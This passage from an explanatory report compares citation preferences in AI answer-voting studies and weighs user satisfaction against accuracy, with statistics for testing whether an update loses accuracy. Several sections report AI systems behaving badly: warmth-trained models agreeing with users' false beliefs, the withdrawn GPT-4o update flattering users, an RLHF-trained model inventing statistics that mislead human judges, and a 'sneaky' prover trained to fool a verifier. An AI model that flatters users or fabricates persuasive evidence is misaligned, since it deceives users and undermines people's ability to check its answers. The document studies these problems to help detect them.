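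diversity = −sum over sources of (share of citations × log2 of that share).

Four citations to four different papers have a diversity of 2. The diversity is 0.81 if three of the four go to the same paper, and 0 if all four do.

The table converts each result to the percentage-point change in an answer's chance of winning when a feature increases by one standard deviation. The first two rows assume standardised features and evenly matched answers.

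| Votes and analysis | Number of citations | Diversity | Faulty citations | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search Arena, Miroyan and colleagues | +5.2 | not measured | +6.7 (irrelevant) | +8.3 |
| SciArena, Zhao and colleagues | +1.0 | not measured | −3.8 (irrelevant or contradicting) | +3.5 |
| SciArena, Hou and colleagues | −3.5 | +1.8 | not measured | −1.2 (not significant) |
| ResearchQA, Hou and colleagues | −6.5 | +11.7 | −10.1 (mismatched) | +21.4 |

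The change from +1.0 to −3.5 probably comes from the method, because both figures are from the same site and so expertise and question type cannot easily explain it. Hou and colleagues estimate the effect of more citations at a fixed level of diversity, which largely means citing the same papers again. Zhao and colleagues count repeated citations and new sources together. Readers may well like an additional paper but dislike a fifth mention of one they have already seen, in which case both results would be right. Hou and colleagues also adjusted for unique content and left out ties and answers with no citations.

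The contrast between Search Arena and SciArena is harder to attribute to method, since both original analyses used much the same model. Question type does not explain it convincingly either. In Search Arena, the number of citations mattered most for analytical questions and had no significant effect when users asked for guidance. SciArena's questions are mostly about concepts, the state of research and open problems, so if the same pattern held, citations should have mattered a great deal there.

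Expertise is a more plausible explanation for the difference, because a researcher may recognise a cited paper and know that it is about something else. But the SciArena voters had also received training, and both answers in each contest drew on the same passages. If sharing passages made the numbers of citations more similar, one standard deviation would represent fewer citations, and the coefficient would be smaller even if voters cared just as much about each citation. The two studies also used different models to check the citations, and SciArena put irrelevant and contradicting citations in a single category. Expertise probably accounts for some of the difference, but these data cannot show how much.

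In ResearchQA, a mismatched citation is a number in the text with no entry in the reference list, or an entry that is never cited in the text. Voters can see this without opening a source, so the 10.1-point penalty for mismatches doesn't show that experts detect unsupported claims. Every comparison in that set was also between gpt-4.1-mini and gemini-2.5-flash. If experts preferred one model for other reasons, anything more common in the other model's answers, such as mismatched citations, would look like a cause of its losses.

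Model judges differ from both groups of voters. Hou and colleagues gave four open models the same pairs of answers, without access to the sources. On the SciArena pairs, all four favoured diverse citations more strongly than the researchers had, with effects of 5.2 to 7.5 points, compared with 1.8 for the researchers. On the ResearchQA pairs, none penalised mismatched references as strongly as the experts had. In Zhao and colleagues' own test, the best model judge picked the researchers' preferred answer 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

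## Weighing satisfaction, trust and transparency against accuracy

Developers use ratings and preference votes to train systems as well as to compare them. This training makes systems produce more of whatever people approve of, and people also approve of some incorrect answers. A new version can therefore please users more while being less accurate, and its developer has to decide whether to release it.

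### Where the goals conflict

Training a system with rewards for pleasing answers can change which answers it gives. Displaying an explanation or using a confident tone can make users more likely to believe an answer, even when the answer itself is unchanged. Answers that users can check also take longer to read and verify.

An accuracy test can detect damage from training but not the effect of a new display, which leaves the system's accuracy unchanged. Measuring that effect requires a study of what users accept, and the study must also record how long they spend checking. In the fact-checking experiment with GPT-3.5, for example, people took more than twice as long with passages as with explanations.

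Satisfaction and trust often don't conflict with accuracy, because people like and trust correct answers when they can recognise them. The experiments on refusals and on the 12-item trust scale both found this. But it depends on users noticing errors, which is easier with a shop's opening hours than with the date of a battle.

### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a friendlier style makes models less accurate. They took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style while keeping the facts the same. They then fine-tuned (further trained) five models on these examples, ranging from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o.

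The original and warm versions answered the same questions from four tests. The originals got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the test and model.

| Test | Subject | Questions | Rise in errors after warmth training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 500 | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 500 | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 125 | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 500 | 4.9 |

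The average rise, adjusted for model and test, was 7.4 percentage points. The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any average in the table. That range presumably describes the worst combinations of model, test and wording, so 7.4 is the better figure for plain questions.

The researchers then added personal remarks to the questions. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When the user stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the gap was 11 points, or 12.1 if the user also made an emotional remark. In one example, a user who felt down said they thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected them, while the warm one sympathised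 and agreed. Researchers call this tendency to affirm users' beliefs, right or wrong, sycophancy.

Several controls help rule out other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise from 7.4 to 7.0 points. They did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have noticed almost no difference. The exception was Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on broad knowledge.

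For the most informative control, the researchers fine-tuned "cold" versions of three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, neutral style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so fine-tuning on these conversations did not by itself cause the accuracy losses in those three models. Instructing the models to be warm, without fine-tuning, also increased errors, but by a smaller amount and less consistently.

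### A dispute about the cause

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, once with ChatGPT's original replies and once with warm rewrites. The earlier study also used three of their tests, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA. Averaged over those tests and the three models, accuracy fell by 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 with the warm ones, so on this evidence warmth did not add to the decline. Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to the mismatch between long conversations in training and single factual questions in the tests.

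The two results conflict less than the titles suggest. The cold control covered only larger models, from Qwen-32b upwards, while Shi and colleagues used only small ones and about ten times as many conversations. Small models may lose accuracy from almost any such retraining, which would also fit Llama-8b's loss of broad knowledge. The cold control is still good evidence that warmth caused errors in the larger models.

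In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues trained on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. This warm training lowered scores on the same three tests by just 0.6 points on average, but it made the models only slightly warmer. Llama's rating on a counselling test rose from 3.47 to 3.61, compared with 4.28 after training on the warm conversations.

Warm training still lowered all three models' scores, by 9 to 23 points, on an honesty test that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Versions trained to vary their tone with the subject scored higher than the warm versions for all three models (42% against 27%, 51% against 22%, and 62% against 55%). The two versions used the same prompts and differed mainly in tone, so the abstract's claim that warmth is not the root cause is too strong. The test has only 125 items, but the direction of the effect was the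 same in all three models.

### Whether newer models still have the problem

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations with a simulated user. The user sent five messages and pressed for a particular answer, for example by citing anxiety about a performance review to justify manipulating test data. In 390 scenarios, a model judge checked whether the assistant gave in or flattered the user. In another 110, it checked whether the assistant ignored or distorted what the user had shared about their feelings, or overrode their choices.

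With the baseline instructions, the models failed on sycophancy in 26% to 64% of the scenarios. The researchers then tried instructions that put accuracy first. For four models, they also tried instructions that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. The table gives failure rates for two of the models.

| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash, unsupportive | GPT-6 Astra, sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra, unsupportive |
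|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

Newer models therefore still show a tradeoff between accuracy and warmth, but instructions aimed at both avoid most of it. This suggests that greater accuracy doesn't always have to reduce warmth. The researchers tuned the combined instructions by hand for this benchmark, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere.

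The failure rates do not show how often the models give in to ordinary users, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two candidates for each scenario and, where a DeepSeek model failed only one, kept that one. They also measured behaviour under pressure rather than accuracy on factual questions, so their results cannot update the 7.4-point estimate. The results do suggest testing for sycophancy over several turns, since 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the assistant's first reply and a test that asks each question once would miss nearly all of them.

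### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, each with its own weight. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company attributes answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous" to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

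Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's own test sets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release. It went ahead because of the positive user data. By the Sunday after the release, the problem was clear. The company changed the model's instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

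This is a company's early account of its own mistake, and it contains no figures for satisfaction, accuracy or flattery. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and recent data, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The account is more useful as evidence about measurement, because favourable ratings from a trial with real users did not reveal a fault that became obvious within days, and the company trusted those ratings over its testers' doubts.

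### Training on approval can make errors harder to detect

In an earlier experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training a language model on human approval affects people's ability to judge its answers. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a program called a reward model learns to predict which answers people will approve of, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

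The researchers used Llama-2-7B, a small model for its time. It read a long passage, chose one of two answers to a question and argued for its choice. They trained it in two ways, once with a reward model that predicted people's judgments of such arguments and once with a reward model that predicted votes on Chatbot Arena. Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage available, and earned $3 if they were right and $1.50 if not.

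| Reward model | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |

The model's accuracy barely changed. With the first reward model, people were wrong more often than chance. Before the training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent or based on irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and the model's invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model made up economic statistics, and an evaluator gave them as a reason for agreeing.

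Wen and colleagues also trained a model on correctness instead of predicted approval. Its accuracy improved, and its wrong answers misled people far less often, so the damage came from rewarding predicted approval rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Arena voters tend to favour longer answers and more citations, so a reward model based on their votes can reinforce both even when neither makes an answer more accurate.

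Three minutes is too short to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) carefully, so people had to depend on the argument. With more time, they might have caught more errors. Today's models and training methods are very different, so the acceptance rates probably don't apply to them. The experiment does show why approval is a risky measure of a model trained on approval. A developer who tracked only approval and accuracy would have seen a more popular model that was no less accurate, and would have missed the rise of about 24 points in overreliance.

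### What it costs to make answers checkable

Training only for accuracy can also make answers harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, though they were often still correct. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. According to OpenAI, the contractors made nearly twice as many errors as they did with less optimised solutions.

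To keep solutions checkable, the researchers trained two models against each other in repeated rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A large model, the prover, practises two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns them for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
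3. The verifier trains again, now with the latest solutions from both roles.

Over the rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate and easier for the contractors to judge. By the end, they were as easy to judge as the model's original solutions and much more often correct. But the model was still less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correct answers.

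Whether that price is worth paying depends on how well people check and how harmful errors are. Suppose users accept everything from the 80% system but can check the 60% system perfectly. For every 100 questions, the first system leaves them with 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and the second with 60 right answers and none wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point, a rejected one nothing, and an accepted wrong one loses k points, as in the scoring of declined answers, the checkable system is better when

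60 > 80 − 20k,

which means that k must be above 1. If users miss a quarter of the checkable system's errors, they accept 10 wrong answers, and k must be above 2. If they miss half, the checkable system can never win, because users accept 20 wrong answers from either system.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They trained the solver only for accuracy, then trained the translator to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier could check them. On 1,024 grade-school problems, the solver got 57.0% right, and the translated solutions were right for 56.9%. When they instead trained a single model, using much the same method as Kirchner and colleagues, it got only 22.3% right. Kim and Lee suggest that part of this shortfall may have arisen because the single model could not reason before writing its solution.

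This is promising, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They call a translation "faithful" if it reaches the same final answer as the solver, even if it does not show how the solver reached that answer.

### Testing whether a new version is less accurate

Suppose a new version of a system raises satisfaction, but its accuracy is 86% on 1,000 questions, while the old version got 88% on another 1,000. The 95% interval for the change is

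−2 ± 1.96 × √(88 × 12 / 1,000 + 86 × 14 / 1,000) = −2 ± 2.9 percentage points,

or about −4.9 to +0.9. The interval includes zero, so the fall is not statistically significant. But it would be a mistake to report that accuracy had not changed, because the data are also compatible with a loss of more than 4 points.

To show that accuracy has held up, the developer needs a non-inferiority test. This means deciding in advance on the largest acceptable loss, called the margin, and accepting the new version only if the whole interval lies above that loss. With a margin of 1 point, the interval would have to lie entirely above −1. If both versions really have an accuracy of p, the number of questions needed for each is

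n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / margin².

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval, and the 0.84 gives the new version an 80% chance of passing if it is truly as accurate as the old one. For p = 0.88 and a margin of 0.01, n is roughly 16,600 per version. Tripling the margin to 0.03 divides n by nine, to about 1,840.

It takes fewer questions if both versions answer the same ones. With separate sets, one version may do worse simply because it got harder questions, and the interval has to allow for this. With a shared set, the developer can compare the two answers to each question:

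| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 830 | 50 |
| Old version wrong | 30 | 90 |

The accuracies are still 88% and 86%. But on 920 questions the versions did equally well or badly, and only the other 80 show a difference. The interval is now

−2 ± 1.96 × √(80 − 20² / 1,000) / 10 = −2 ± 1.7 percentage points,

or about −3.7 to −0.3. The same 2-point drop is now evidence of a real loss. McNemar's test, which compares the 50 questions lost with the 30 gained, gives a p-value of about 0.03. Ibrahim and colleagues used this test to compare warm and original models on identical prompts.

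If the versions differ on 8% of questions, ruling out a 1-point loss takes about 7.85 × 0.08 / 0.01², or 6,300 shared questions, instead of 16,600 for each version. The reduction is smaller when the versions are less similar. If their successes were unrelated, they would differ on about 23% of questions, and sharing questions would barely improve precision. Some of the disagreement may also come from random variation in the answers, which the developer can reduce by asking each question several times and averaging the results.

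The choice of questions matters as much as their number. The warm models stayed accurate on standard tests but did worst when users were sad or mistaken. A developer should test such messages separately, with their own margin for acceptable accuracy loss, because a large loss on a small share of questions hardly changes the overall average.

### Three ways to decide

Suppose the developer can now measure all the differences precisely and has three versions to choose from. The "checking" version is the old one plus a display that prompts users to open sources, so the two are equally accurate. The numbers are invented.

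| Version | Accuracy | Satisfied users | Users' final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 88% | 72% | 77% |
| Warmer | 86% | 80% | 75% |
| Checking | 88% | 68% | 81% |

The developer could combine accuracy and satisfaction into one weighted score. With equal weights, the warmer version scores 83, the old version 80 and the checking version 78. A weighted score lets a large gain in satisfaction outweigh a trivial loss of accuracy, and it makes the developer state how much each matters. But the weights are hard to defend. The warmer version beats the old one whenever satisfaction counts for more than 20% of the score, and reporting satisfaction on a different scale would change that threshold. A high enough satisfaction score can also offset any number of errors. The risk is greater when the score guides training, since the system may learn to please users in ways unrelated to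 accuracy. The GPT-4o update shows how adding one signal to a weighted mixture may upset the balance.

Another rule is to set a minimum accuracy and choose the version above it that satisfies the most users. With a minimum of 87%, that is the old version, because the warmer one is not accurate enough and the checking one satisfies fewer users. Under this rule, a version cannot make up for a serious loss of accuracy by being popular. After the withdrawal, OpenAI adopted a related policy for behaviour, and said that problems such as hallucination and deception could block a release even when user trials look good.

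Choosing the minimum still takes judgment, and accuracy above it earns no credit, so a version with 95% accuracy would lose to a slightly more pleasant one with 87%. An overall minimum can also hide poor answers on a dangerous subject, so drug doses need a stricter minimum than film trivia. A version that scores 86% on 1,000 questions has a confidence interval of about 84% to 88%, so this result does not establish that it meets even an 85% minimum. If the rule instead limits the loss from one version to the next, five updates that each lose 1 point would all pass, even though accuracy falls 5 points in total. Comparing every update with the same fixed version prevents this.

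The third option is to choose the version that leaves users with the most correct final answers, which here is the checking version. This comes closest to the purpose of question answering, and it is the only one of the three that takes account of whether users believe the right answers. It can favour a less accurate system. The formula from the break-even calculation and the acceptance rates from the experiment with Theta give 68.4% correct final answers for a system that is right 88% of the time and shows only sources, and 71.9% for one that is right 86% of the time but also shows explanations.

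However, measuring final answers requires participants and questions with known answers, so it is too slow and expensive to repeat for every update. It also leaves out the time people spend and the harm each error does, unless researchers measure those too. And it counts only people who use the system, so if the checking version annoys users enough that they switch to a less accurate product, its 81% will overstate how much it helps.

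For routine updates, the safest of these rules is to require a minimum accuracy for each kind of question, because developers can apply it without new participants and a high satisfaction score cannot override it. But this rule cannot detect harm from a new display, so a change to explanations, sources or tone also calls for a study of users' final answers. A weighted score is easiest to defend when choosing among versions that have already passed both checks.
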